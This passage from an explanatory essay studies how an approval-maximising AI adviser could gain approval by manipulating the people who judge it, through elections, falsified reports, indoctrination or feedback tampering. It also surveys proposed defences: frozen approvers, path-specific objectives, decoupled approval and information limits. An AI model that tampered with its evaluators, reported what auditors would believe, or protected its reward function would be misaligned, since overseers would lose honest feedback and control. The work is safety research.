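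On the other hand, a capable AI might generalise from the rewards it has received to any reward it can foresee. Krueger and colleagues' agents also show that designing a learner to maximise only immediate reward doesn't guarantee that it will behave that way, since an outer loop can favour agents that give up immediate reward for later reward. But their agents had already received the later reward when the outer loop selected them, whereas the party's reward would still be only a promise.

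## When a changed mind or a new judge is an improvement

Many of the best things a government does change the people who will later judge it. Schools produce voters who can follow an argument about infection rates. A public inquiry can show a president that a plan they were proud of caused deaths, and an election can replace a poor leader with one who judges more honestly. In the adviser's calculation, these are all belief effects or composition effects, like those that put plan D ahead of plan A.

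A rule against ever changing who approves or what they believe would preserve the mistakes people make today. If the public wrongly believed that challenge trials kill most volunteers, an adviser could never propose publishing the true death rate. The rule would also most benefit the governments with the most to hide. Confidence in corrupt governments fell when people got mobile internet, so a ban on changing approvers' beliefs would have kept those people offline. No government can keep the same approvers with the same beliefs anyway, because old voters die, young ones replace them, and ministers learn on the job.

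Christiano's approval-directed agents rely on a human overseer's present judgment, but they are still supposed to want that overseer to become wiser and know more. On Arbital, Christiano calls the resulting instability "a feature, not a bug". *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems can go wrong both by changing people's values illegitimately and by preventing legitimate changes.

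A better judge may also be harsher. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines a novelist whose literary standards will rise so much if she writes her book that she'll wish she hadn't written it. Good schools can likewise make voters more critical of the government that built them. If well-taught voters would approve of a mediocre vaccine programme 40% of the time and badly taught ones 55%, an adviser that maximises approval will recommend the bad schools.

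So a defence has to tell good changes from bad ones. Three cases are useful for testing how it might do so:

- The inquiry: an independent judge takes evidence about the vaccine programme and publishes a report, and the president changes their mind after reading it.
- The curriculum: the ruling party writes the school history course, and ten years later most young voters think the programme was a triumph.
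- The franchise: a law gives the vote to adults who never had it, and approval rises because they like the government that included them.

Most people would welcome the inquiry and the wider franchise but object to the curriculum. Four criteria might explain why, though each fails in at least one case.

### Asking the earlier self

Perhaps a change is acceptable if the people who judge today would agree to it knowing how it would come about, but this test can give the wrong answer. A president would presumably refuse to have an aide flatter them for two years, and an open-minded president would agree to an inquiry, but a president with something to hide would refuse the inquiry too. Existing voters may not want to extend the vote, since every new voter dilutes their own. If the party is popular, parents may gladly accept its curriculum, and a six-year-old is too young to judge it.

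The philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman, which Pettigrew retells, seems to support siding with the earlier self. Pyotr, a young socialist, signs a document giving the land he will inherit to the peasants who farm it. Only his wife, Anna, can cancel the document, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, because he fears that age will make him conservative. Years later he asks her to cancel it, and Parfit thinks she should refuse.

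But suppose the young Pyotr had despised the peasants, feared that he might become generous, and made Anna promise never to let him give them anything. Hardly anyone would want her to keep that promise. The young Pyotr has the same claim to bind his older self in both versions, so our sympathy seems to depend on what he wanted rather than on his having wanted it first.

### Asking the later self

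If we ask people afterwards instead, the curriculum passes easily, because it teaches pupils to approve of what it teaches. A minister whom the inquiry blames may never accept its findings. New voters will be glad to have the vote, but so would any group that a government enrolled just to win an election.

Pettigrew argues that "I'll be glad I did it" is a bad argument even when only one person is involved. In one example, Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceives now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. In three months the risk will be gone. She'll love her child and be equally glad of her choice whether she conceives now or waits. Since her later feelings would support either choice, her present preference for a healthy child should decide the matter.

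Choosing the option you will later endorse can even lead to the worse outcome. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a cafeteria offers two menus. With the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you eat the sorbet. With the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, but the ice cream slightly less, and then you eat the ice cream. The first is clearly the better dinner, but only the second leaves you preferring the dessert you ate to the other one.

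People can lower their hopes without a pill. The social theorist Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, describes *adaptive preference formation* as unconsciously altering our preferences to fit the options we have. Elster pointed out that if satisfying people's wants were all that mattered, the fox would lose nothing by being kept away from the grapes. Citizens who have never been able to remove a government may also stop wanting to. An anonymous poll can reveal hidden disapproval, but these citizens don't disapprove.

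Pettigrew's solution is to give some weight to a person's past, present and future values. The result depends heavily on the weights. Aneri can join the police or become a conservation officer. She rates life in the police at 2 but would come to rate it at 18, and she'd rate life as a conservation officer at 6 throughout. If her past, present and future selves count equally, the police job averages 7.3 and the conservation job 6. Equal weights could also make it better for people to learn to love an oppressive society than to reform it, a result Pettigrew finds intolerable.

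Pettigrew therefore suggests giving less weight to future selves whose values are further from the present ones. If Aneri's future self in the police gets less than a quarter of the weight, she chooses conservation. This approach makes both indoctrination and learning harder to justify, because a voter whose values changed through honest inquiry may have moved as far as one who changed under the party's curriculum. Pettigrew also considers giving no weight to a self that has come to value the oppression around it. That would exclude the worst cases, but somebody would first have to decide which values are impermissible.

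### True information and open argument

A third criterion accepts a change only if it comes about through true information and open argument. This rules out lies and brainwashing, and a good inquiry meets it. But true evidence can mislead if somebody selects it, and whoever sets an inquiry's terms of reference selects its evidence. An inquiry confined to the trials could be honest and public without examining why the factories went to marginal districts. The party's textbook could also contain only true sentences, and lessons based on it could include open debate about which of the party's achievements mattered most.

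The criterion would also rule out much of what makes people better judges. Small children learn by imitation and trust to read, take turns and check their work, long before they can assess the arguments for doing so. A president who recovers from depression with the help of medication may judge past decisions more fairly without having heard anything new.

Honest reflection is not always safe either. Christiano warns on Arbital that someone who thinks about a question for a very long time may come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that they are living in a simulation. This is one reason to ask what an overseer would say after a few hours of thought rather than a few centuries.

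A criterion about information and argument also has a more basic gap. Extending the franchise raises approval without changing anybody's beliefs, so we can't use the criterion to decide whether the new voters belong in the electorate.

### Whether the influence survives disclosure

Manipulation often stops working when its target finds out about it. Colburn calls an influence on someone's commitments *covert* if it is hidden from them and would no longer explain those commitments if it weren't. Suppose a cinema flashes advertisements for ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice, and people in the audience then want ice cream and think it's for the taste. Anyone who learns about the trick will either find their own reasons for wanting ice cream or come to see the desire as an unwanted craving. Similarly, the fox couldn't go on believing that the grapes were sour if he knew that he believed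 it only because they were too high.

Colburn contrasts this with *character planning*, in which people knowingly adjust their wants to what is possible. A president who can't speed up a trial and decides to stop fretting about it is planning their character. One who comes to believe that speed never mattered, without realising why, is more like the fox.

A confident party can pass this test. It can announce that its history course exists to make children loyal, and graduates who hear this may reply that schools ought to teach loyalty, giving reasons they learned at school. Colburn discusses a similar example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman's upbringing has made her want to obey her husband and want to have only obedient desires. She'll approve of her obedience if she reflects on it, but her upbringing produced that approval too. Colburn claims that people need to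 be free of covert influence to decide for themselves, but leaves open whether this is enough.

Disclosing the *purpose* of a change is a different test from disclosing what explains a belief, and the purpose test can count against good changes. A party may give more people the vote only because it expects their support, and a president may order an inquiry to ruin a predecessor. If people learned of these motives, they might oppose a just law or dismiss true findings.

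### Eight ways to decide whose ratings count

Carroll and colleagues model this problem mathematically in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions. A Markov decision process, the standard model of a learning agent, describes how the agent's actions change its situation and what reward each action earns. Their *dynamic reward* version adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they rate the AI's actions. The AI can change θ, so the same person may later rate the same action differently.

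If no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the situation *normatively ambiguous*. Somebody then has to choose which ratings the AI should maximise. They compare eight choices:

| Objective | Ratings that count | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | At each moment, those of the person as they are then | The AI may gain by making people easier to please |
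| Final | Those of the person at the end | Earlier objections to the influence count for nothing |
| Initial | Those of the person at the start | Can lock in early views and prevent people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | Real-time ratings, but the AI must leave the course of θ unchanged | Often permits little besides doing nothing |
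| Myopic | Those for the next step only | Less capable, and can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged | Those of one chosen version of the person | Somebody has to decide which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become, none of which may prefer the AI doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

Serving someone's initial wishes doesn't remove the incentive to change them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that maximises his initial ratings pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

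ParetoUD (for "unambiguous desirability") is the most cautious of the eight. It allows the AI to influence a person, but every version of that person can veto anything that version rates as worse than the AI doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues think the model could be extended from one person to a whole society. In that case, an electorate that feared losing power could veto the wider franchise, and an electorate loyal to the party could veto the inquiry.

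They conclude that designers must either accept a system that often does nothing or make contestable judgments about which influences are acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people don't need a theory to help friends whose wishes change. That seems a reasonable standard for an adviser too, though a friend rarely has as much influence over us as a government has over its citizens.

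### Deciding in advance what may influence us

Christiano has suggested that people list in advance the influences they want and let AI protect them from the rest, so that they wouldn't have to inspect every message for subtle manipulation. Making the list would take much the same judgment as deciding what to do tomorrow and trusting tomorrow's self to decide about the day after. People in 2028 would judge whether 2029 was going well, and if it was, people in 2029 would judge 2030. Their reasoning wouldn't have to improve as fast as AI does, because the AI would give them time to become wiser.

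A list can be more specific than any of the four criteria. It could allow inquiries whose chair the government can't dismiss and exclude textbooks written by a party. It would need separate rules about who may join the electorate.

Mistakes could accumulate, however. Suppose each year's public has a 5% chance of admitting an influence that damages its later judgment. The chance of avoiding this for ten years is only 60%, and people whose judgment has suffered may not notice. Christiano admits the process is a bit scary but thinks it's no worse than what people already do, since everyone relies on their present judgment to plan the next year of their life.

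Christiano credits Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, with raising a harder problem. People's views develop largely through contact with other people, who are often competing with one another. Suppose the list permits conversations with neighbours. Neighbours on both sides of an argument about the vaccine programme could ask an AI how to win it. Banning such conversations would remove one of the main ways people correct their mistakes, but allowing them would expose people to the most persuasive arguments the AIs could find. Christiano doesn't offer a way to keep the correction without the AI-supplied persuasion, and he doesn't have much confidence that people would handle the process well.

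### Different verdicts on the same numbers

Carroll and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a better formula would solve the problem. In one of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she rates being nudged at −100. Once she has energy, she rates it at +100, even for times when she is tired. Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist, has the same ratings, and the AI's actions have the same effects on both people. Yet many people would side with the energetic Diana and with the original Bob. A formula that uses only the ratings and the effects must give the same answer for both.

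The same thing can happen when a law extends the vote. Suppose 400 of a country's 1,000 voters approve of the government. One law would give the vote to 500 residents whom earlier governments excluded because of their ethnicity. Another would give it to 500 people abroad who have joined the ruling party. If 400 of the 500 approve in each case, either law raises approval from 40% to 53%. Even perfect forecasts of approval would give an adviser no reason to prefer one law to the other.

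A more detailed model would record where the new voters live and why they couldn't vote before. But somebody would still have to decide that living in a country is a good reason to have a vote there and that loyalty to its ruling party isn't.

To guard against decisions that raise approval by changing who approves or what they believe, people therefore have to decide which of those changes are improvements. Causal analysis can estimate how much approval a plan would gain through an inquiry, a textbook or a new electoral roll, but it can't determine which of those gains should count. People can decide this without a general theory, for instance by guaranteeing adult residents the vote in a constitution or fixing an inquiry's powers by law. They should decide before they see the forecasts, because a leader who can decide afterwards can choose whichever changes raise approval.

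## Calculating approval with the approver held fixed

Once people decide which changes to an approver shouldn't earn an adviser credit, they can exclude those changes from the adviser's calculation. The adviser then scores each option by what the approver would say about its results if the option hadn't changed the approver in those ways.

To do this, somebody has to choose a default, *d*, such as an ordinary vaccine programme with a normal election and independent reports. The frozen score of option *a* is:

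Σ P(*i* holds office | *d*) × P(*i* approves | results of *a*, with reporting and critics' safety as under *d*)

The calculation lets the option affect whether the vaccine works but holds three things at their default values: each possible approver's chance of holding office, the rule that turns results into reports, and what happens to people who say no. With plan A's even election and honest reports as the default, A stays at 61.5%, while plans B, C and D all drop to 48%.

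The adviser has to hold the reporting rule fixed while letting the report vary with the outcome. If it held fixed the president's belief that the vaccine had worked, every plan would get the same score, even one that failed.

### Judging the future with today's people

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed an early version of this idea in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), a book first released in 2014. His proposed AI learns a model of every person. To score a possible future, it lets the model of each present-day person explore a simulation of that future and rate it from 0 to 1. Because the raters are models of people as they are now, the AI gains nothing by altering people's brains to make them easier to please, or by creating new people who are easier to please.

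Hibbard counts a dead person's rating as zero because leaving it out could reward the AI for the deaths of people who are hard to please. A similar rule would have changed the result in the Boston-style example, where a mayor won with 50.6% of the vote after 5,000 opponents moved away. Counting those opponents as votes against would reduce the mayor's share to 48.1%.

The values of a fixed set of raters can go out of date. Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI kept serving our old values for ever, and asks whether we would want the world run today according to the prejudices of past centuries. The AI should therefore keep updating to people's current values, but an AI that maximises the ratings of today's people may have a reason to prevent those updates.

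Hibbard proposes using the values people held just before each action and adding a filter. The AI compares how people before and after the action would rate the same events. If the later people would rate them more highly, the action has made people easier to please or has created people who are, so it gets a value of zero.

Hibbard offers three possible conditions for passing. Suppose a new school history course leads people to rate the same vaccine programme 8 points lower after one year, 2 points lower after two and 6 points higher after three. The course fails the strictest condition, which allows no increase at any time. It passes a condition on the average, because the average change is negative, but fails a condition on the trend, which gives later years more weight. A party that wanted the course could argue for using the average.

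The filter also applies only when approval rises, so it would block an honest inquiry that made people think better of an unpopular programme but allow a dishonest campaign that turned them against a good one.

### Ratings as if the action had not happened

Christiano suggested a simpler rule, in which Arthur, the approval-directed agent, asks how Hugh would rate an action if Arthur didn't take it. In the earlier example, Arthur would then never hack Hugh's mind, whatever he expected himself to do, because only the normal Hugh would give ratings.

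Holding the approver fixed stops a plan from winning approval by changing Hugh, but it doesn't remove biases he already has, so it doesn't help if he would approve of the manipulation anyway. It also doesn't help if someone else has already taken Hugh's place and approves of whatever keeps them there. Christiano thought outsiders were the main remaining weakness. As an example of the first problem, a president who badly wants an ally to win might say yes if asked today about putting factories in marginal districts.

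### When the adviser foresees a new president

A reinforcement-learning agent can judge simulated futures by its current reward function, the rule for rating how good each situation is. It then gains nothing by rewriting the rule to give itself higher marks later. But Everitt and Hutter show that it has a reason to protect the current rule if it foresees that a changed one would guide its later actions.

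An adviser that judges every plan by the current president's standards could do the same thing. Suppose the vaccine programme will outlast the president's term, and an ally would finish it but a rival would cancel it. Plan A then has a 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% chance of producing a vaccine, and plan B has a 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% chance. The adviser again prefers plan B, which helps the ally win, but this time because the ally would carry out the current president's wishes.

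Everitt and Hutter's alternative is an agent that plans as if its current rule would guide all its later actions. It has no reason to protect the rule or to change it, but it may start something that nobody can stop. In their example, an agent launches an unstoppable diamond-making process even though it can predict that its user will want only a million diamonds. A government adviser like this might recommend a twenty-year contract that the government can't cancel.

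The argument that this agent has no reason to tamper assumes that changing the rule doesn't directly affect the rest of the world, and that the current rule assigns no value to which rules come later. Both assumptions fit governments badly, because a new president changes a great deal and presidents usually care who succeeds them.

### Freezing only the unwanted paths

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a general method that covers several earlier proposals. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and if deliberate action can easily do harm through it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Let *Z* be the delicate part and *Z_d* the value it would take under the default action. The agent chooses the action *a* with the highest

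E[*U* under *a*, with *Z* set to *Z_d*].

*Z* keeps its default value everywhere in the calculation, including where it affects the results. This solves the problem of the cancelled programme. Both plans now have a 50% chance of being cancelled, so A has a 35% chance of producing a vaccine and B has a 20% chance.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay on the short path, so it goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path. An adviser built like this could adapt its advice after an election that it hadn't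 tried to influence.

### Who picks the default

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to set the default. For the president's adviser, they might be:

- Simulate what would happen to the election and the reports under a trusted policy, such as the ministry's usual procedure.
- Project how these things normally change from year to year.
- Hold them at today's values, so that today's president judges everything.

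In each case, the default must not depend on the option the adviser is considering, but a default that meets this condition can still be a bad one. For example, if the programme's managers already disguise failures as they would under plan C, and that is used as the default, A scores 72.3% and the other plans 69.6%, so A's lead shrinks from 13.5 points to 2.7.

When possible approvers want different things, the default can decide which plan wins. Suppose the ally would approve of a plan for the cities with probability 0.8 and a plan for the countryside with probability 0.5, while the rival would approve of them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. With even election odds, the countryside plan has the higher expected approval, 60% to 55%. If the default gives the ally a 70% chance of winning, the city plan is ahead, 65% to 56%. A leader who can set the default after seeing the forecasts can therefore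 choose which plan wins, so someone else should set it beforehand.

A default approver may also lack knowledge needed for the verdict. If scientists discover a side effect of the vaccine next year, today's president can't take it into account. The designers can reduce this problem by freezing the person and their values but still giving them honest news of the results, as Hibbard's simulated tours of the future do. But learning enough to judge an unfamiliar future may change what the person wants, and it's then unclear whether they are still the approver the designers meant to freeze. If the designers never allow such changes, they get the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues warn about when an AI serves only people's initial wishes.

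### Indifferent advisers can still change the approver

An adviser with no incentive to change an approver can still recommend an option that does. B, C and D all have a frozen score of 48%, so if the staff drafted only those three, the adviser would have no reason to avoid D. If D's chance of success rose by one percentage point, the adviser would recommend it.

The calculation can also hide damage. Suppose abolishing the independent audit office would speed up the programme and raise its chance of success from 70% to 71%. The adviser calculates the frozen score as if honest reports would continue, so the score rises from 61.5% to 61.95%. The adviser would recommend abolishing the office because it counts the extra speed but not the loss of the audits. The president would then find it harder to learn the truth about this programme and every later one, even though the adviser wasn't trying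 to deceive the president.

Farquhar and colleagues found side effects like this in an experiment with Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. Recommenders with path-specific objectives changed users' preferences more slowly than ordinary ones, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But the preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when a program chose the topics at random. Accurate recommenders tend to show people the same topics repeatedly, which strengthens their existing interests.

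The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part of the world is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a hammer. They suggest political beliefs may be fairly stable because these beliefs already withstand pressure from many directions, but admit that stability is hard to prove. A statistics office with a small budget and a director whom the president can dismiss doesn't seem very stable.

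Governments could add separate limits, such as a ban on any plan that weakens the audit office. These address the change itself rather than the reason for it. They also need exceptions for changes that people want, such as giving more people the vote.

### An audit by effects

A leader can use the same calculations without having to pick the plan with the highest frozen score. For each option, the adviser reports the quality, composition, belief and reporting effects separately, and flags any option that leads on predicted approval but not on the frozen score. The adviser would flag D, which leads A by 20.6 points on predicted approval although its quality effect is −13.5. People can then look at what produced the difference, and might accept a flagged plan that gained approval by giving excluded residents the vote but reject one that gained it by moving factories to marginal districts.

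The audit also needs an agreed default for the election and reports, because an adviser that could choose them could make almost any loss of quality look small. The quality effect is −13.5 points under A's election and reports, but it would be only −2.5 points under D's, because most failures would look like successes.

A more serious weakness is that the adviser supplies the numbers. The president's verdict two years later can test the forecast of 82.1% for D, but not the adviser's account of where the approval came from, because nobody can run D with A's election and reports. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't measure effects along chosen paths of more than one step, although simulations can estimate them under further assumptions.

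Some of the inputs are easier to check. The leader can ask for the chance that the vaccine will work, the chance that each candidate will win, and the share of failures that the managers will report as successes. These figures have to be consistent with one another. In the example, even a plan that was certain to succeed would score only 75% with an even election and honest reports, so the adviser couldn't attribute all of D's 82.1% to good results. Outsiders can also compare the election forecasts with what happened, and the vaccine forecasts too if someone independent records the results. But the rejected plans remain untested, and nobody sees what verdict a misled president would have given on honest evidence.

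### Training the adviser to answer honestly

The auditors might try to solve this by training the adviser on past programmes, rewarding it when it correctly explains where each programme's approval came from. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that such training can't guarantee an honest adviser, even if the auditors never make a mistake during it.

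As with the camera guarding a diamond, correct feedback can't distinguish an honest agent from one that reports what its evaluator would believe. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind an *evaluation simulator*. For example, auditors might correctly explain every programme in the training data but be fooled by a new kind of false report. An honest agent would warn them about the false report, while an evaluation simulator would repeat their mistake.

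Friedl and colleagues' main theorem, from June 2026, applies under these assumptions:

- The evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. It is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation.
- The training has no preference between agents that perform equally well. It doesn't, for instance, examine how they work inside.
- The agents are *robustly capable*, which means that they respond optimally to every set of conditions used in training.
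- The agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and each question asks for the value of one of them.
- The agent isn't mistaken about what it directly observes.

Under these assumptions, the training may produce an evaluation simulator. The theorem gives no probability for this, so it doesn't show that an honest adviser is unlikely.

A companion theorem has the harsher conclusion that every robustly capable agent will be an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the president's adviser, because it assumes that the agent's answers affect nothing except its score, and the adviser's answers change which plan the government adopts. If it did apply, it would seem worrying for a government, since auditors surely make predictable mistakes.

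Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback from interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, but they don't offer a solution. The main theorem doesn't rule this approach out because it covers only training that can't distinguish between equally capable agents. Until such methods are reliable, an audit by effects is more useful for finding plans that deserve a closer look than for certifying that a plan is harmless.

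### Keeping information from the adviser

Leaders could also try to keep the adviser from learning how to influence approvers. In the earlier example, the adviser recommended plan A when it couldn't forecast elections or dishonest reports, and switched to worse plans as it learned to do so. A government could withhold district polls, the president's media habits and the names of officials who had complained.

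In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study the related problem of how much to tell an AI that may share its designer's aims or may want the opposite. The AI chooses which patients get a treatment that helps some and harms others. The designer gains 1 for each treated patient who benefits, loses 1 for each who doesn't, and gets 0 for each untreated patient. The designer can limit how many patients the AI treats and how much information it gets about them.

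In one example, the treatment would help 8 patients in every 18. If the AI may treat 8 and has unlimited information, a friendly AI picks only patients whom the treatment helps and scores +8, while a hostile one picks only patients whom it harms and scores −8. A designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8 values this arrangement at −2, and would do better to treat nobody.

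Now suppose the AI may treat only 3 patients. It has enough information to identify patients who will certainly benefit, but not to identify any group in which fewer than a third would. A friendly AI still scores +3. A hostile AI can't avoid helping one of the three, so it scores −1. The designer values this arrangement at +0.5.

Fudenberg and Liang prove that if the AI's information is unrestricted, each extra unit of best-case gain adds a unit of worst-case loss, so limiting the number of treatments wouldn't have been enough. The designer can improve on this by restricting information in one direction. When a treatment is more likely to harm than to help, the AI should get information that can reveal clear benefit, but less that can reveal clear harm.

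They also find that a cautious designer should rely on the AI mainly for groups where the case for treatment is finely balanced. The same might be true of policy. If a plan already looks clearly good or bad, an adviser has less to add and can do more harm by overturning the obvious choice.

A similar one-sided limit might allow the president's adviser detailed data on trials and factories but not on voters and officials. This is only an analogy, because the model restricts information about the treatment's effects, not about the people who will judge it. The model also assumes that the AI is either completely friendly or completely hostile. An adviser that maximises approval is neither, because it pursues good results whenever they are the easiest way to get approval. Fudenberg and Liang leave such partly shared aims to later research.

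It may also be hard to keep the information away from a capable adviser. Fudenberg and Liang's designer can choose inputs with known limits on what they reveal, but a language model has probably read about marginal districts and the president's character in training, and it could infer more from the draft plans. If it knew nothing about the approver, it couldn't predict what the approver would value. A compromise would be to tell the model how the president weighs speed, safety and cost, but not how to change the president's mind.

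Even when information is withheld, a government that keeps the advisers with the best approval records can still end up selecting those whose plans change the approvers. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with the same problem in their recommender experiment by holding users' preferences fixed in the score they used to choose which recommenders to copy. A government could likewise judge its advisers by independently recorded results instead of by the approval their plans received.

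## Judging a decision before its consequences

A government can ask the president to judge a plan now, instead of calculating what an unchanged president would say about it in two years. Once the answer is recorded, the plan can't change it by affecting the election, the official reports or the critics, so an adviser scored on that answer gains nothing from a plan that will produce a friendlier judge later.

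The adviser can still influence the answer by how it presents the plan, and the president has to judge results that don't exist yet. Most difficulties with foresight evaluations come from these two facts.

### The paperclip advertisement

Christiano and colleagues give an example showing that your verdict on a decision can depend heavily on when you give it. A brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips picks a ten-second advertisement for you to watch. Five years later you decide that paperclips are great and spend your time making them. If an AI asks you then whether it should have let you see the advertisement, you'll say yes, though you would have said no if it had described those five years to you beforehand.

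You would have needed the description, because the advertisement looks harmless. Watching yourself think it over during the five years wouldn't help either, since nothing visibly goes wrong. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest comparing all the possible versions of you who saw different advertisements, whom you'd have trusted equally beforehand. Suppose there are 100 of them, and 99 would rate a life of making paperclips at 0.05 out of 1, while the one who saw the marketer's advertisement would rate it at 0.95. The average is 0.059, so an AI that uses the average has no reason to show you the advertisement, even if nobody understands how the advertisement works.

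The average can also be wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people who breathe slightly different air go mad, too gradually for anyone to notice. Most possible versions of you would then be mad, and the sane one, breathing ordinary air, would look manipulated. In such cases Christiano and colleagues would favour the conditions that people are adapted to. They wouldn't simply favour whatever was going to happen anyway, because somebody may already be manipulating people. They call the approach their current best guess and say it needs much more work.

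### Drifting back to hindsight

Judging the five years in advance requires a forecast. A model can learn from the results of past actions what tends to follow each one, and people today can judge its predictions before anyone acts. For the vaccine programme, the president would see how many people each plan is likely to protect and choose on that basis.

This arrangement can unintentionally turn back into a hindsight evaluation. The forecast future may contain technologies, customs and ideologies that today's judges don't understand. The judges may then give up on judging it directly and rank futures by how happy the people in them seem. They would then rank the paperclip makers' future highly, because the paperclip makers seem very happy.

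The same thing happens if the forecaster predicts what people will write about events instead of the events. Plan A has a 70% chance of producing an official report of success. Plan D, whose managers write their own results, has an 88% chance, although its chance of producing a working vaccine is only 40%. A president who sees only the predicted reports will prefer D, even when deciding in advance. The approval-predicting adviser works like the extreme case, in which the forecaster predicts only the evaluation that a future president will write and today's president reads it out.

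The forecasts should therefore describe things that nobody can fake subtly, such as whether people are living normal lives, eating normal food and breathing normal air. Judges would still need a separate way to detect blatant fakes, like the screen in front of the diamond.

Another option is to have people in one possible future judge a different one. Suppose whoever would be president after plan D judges plan A's honestly reported results, and whoever would be president after plan A judges plan D's. A then scores 74.7% and D scores 48%, because the friendly president D helps elect raises A's score instead. However, these future judges would find an unfamiliar world about as hard to understand as today's judges do. Christiano and colleagues add that the judges may also want different things from the people living in the world they judge.

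### A chain of delegates

Today's president may be able to judge outcomes next year but not in 2050. Christiano and colleagues propose a chain of delegates for judging distant futures. The AI considers many people who could judge for you, most of them possible versions of you a day from now, and answers your questions about what happened to each. For example, you might prefer a version who had dinner to one who missed it. The AI then predicts whom your favourite would choose, whom that person would choose, and so on. It takes the action it predicts the last delegate in this long chain would like best.

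Each person judges only the near future, but later delegates can understand questions that are beyond you, such as whether an alien form of life matters morally. Christiano's idea of having each year's public judge only the next year is a slower version of this. The AI mainly has to keep people safe and gather resources for them until they have worked out what they want, so it doesn't need to predict in detail what people will think in the distant future.

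Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that small errors at each step could make the chain go badly wrong, though they think people already run the same risk when they plan their own lives.

A corrupted delegate is more dangerous than a small error, because that delegate chooses the next one. If the third of ten delegates has seen the paperclip advertisement, the fourth will be somebody who loves paperclips, and the tenth probably will be too. With a 5% risk of corruption at each handover, a chain of ten has a 60% chance of staying uncorrupted. Requiring the previous delegate's consent to every choice raises that to 78% if the previous delegate catches half of the corrupted candidates. But the previous delegate may also reject people for having learned something.

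Running several chains from different starting points would reveal a rare accident, since only one of them might end in paperclips. But if every delegate had taken a ruling party's history course, comparing the chains wouldn't reveal the course's influence, because it would affect all of them.

### Asking about an action the agent doesn't take

Researchers have used small AI systems to test simpler ways of separating a supervisor's verdict from the action an agent takes. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent chooses two actions at each step, independently but with the same probabilities. It carries out one and asks its supervisor to rate the other. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely, depending on the rating.

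Suppose an agent spends half its time working, which deserves a mark of 1, and half tampering, which deserves 0. Tampering adds 5 to the supervisor's next mark. In ordinary training, tampering gets 5 and working gets 1, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, a supervisor asked about working gives 1 or 6, depending on whether the agent is tampering at the time, for an average of 3.5. A supervisor asked about tampering gives 0 or 5, for an average of 2.5. Working still averages 1 more than tampering, because the distortion raises both averages equally.

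The general proof is short. Let *k* be the action the agent asks about, δ(*k*) its honest mark and *c* the distortion caused by the action taken. The average change in the agent's behaviour is proportional to

E[(δ(*k*) + *c*) ∇log π(*k*)] = E[δ(*k*) ∇log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇log π(*k*)].

Here π(*k*) is the probability of choosing *k*, and ∇ measures how adjusting the agent's settings would change it. The last factor is always zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so adjusting the settings can't change their sum. The distortion therefore has no effect on average.

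The proof assumes that tampering raises every mark by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise only their own marks. If tampering added 5 only to marks for tampering, it would average 2.5 in the example and score higher than working. Working would still score higher if the agent tampered less than a fifth of the time, so the method may protect an agent that hasn't yet discovered much tampering.

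A government could similarly adopt one vaccine plan and later ask the president about another. A plan would then gain little by helping an ally into office. On honest evidence, the ally is 33 percentage points more likely than the rival to approve of plan A and 36 points more likely to approve of the weaker plans, so electing the ally raises every plan's score by nearly the same amount. But managers who falsify their results raise the score of only the plan they manage, and decoupling wouldn't remove that advantage.

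Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional game. The agent earned 1 point for each small apple and 10 for a large one behind a locked door. The game stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent could change its feedback by pushing or throwing them.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
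| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent can't tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

The 6% tampering rate in the last row is presumably accidental, since that agent gained nothing by moving the blocks. Decoupled approval matched that rate but earned about 7% fewer points. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

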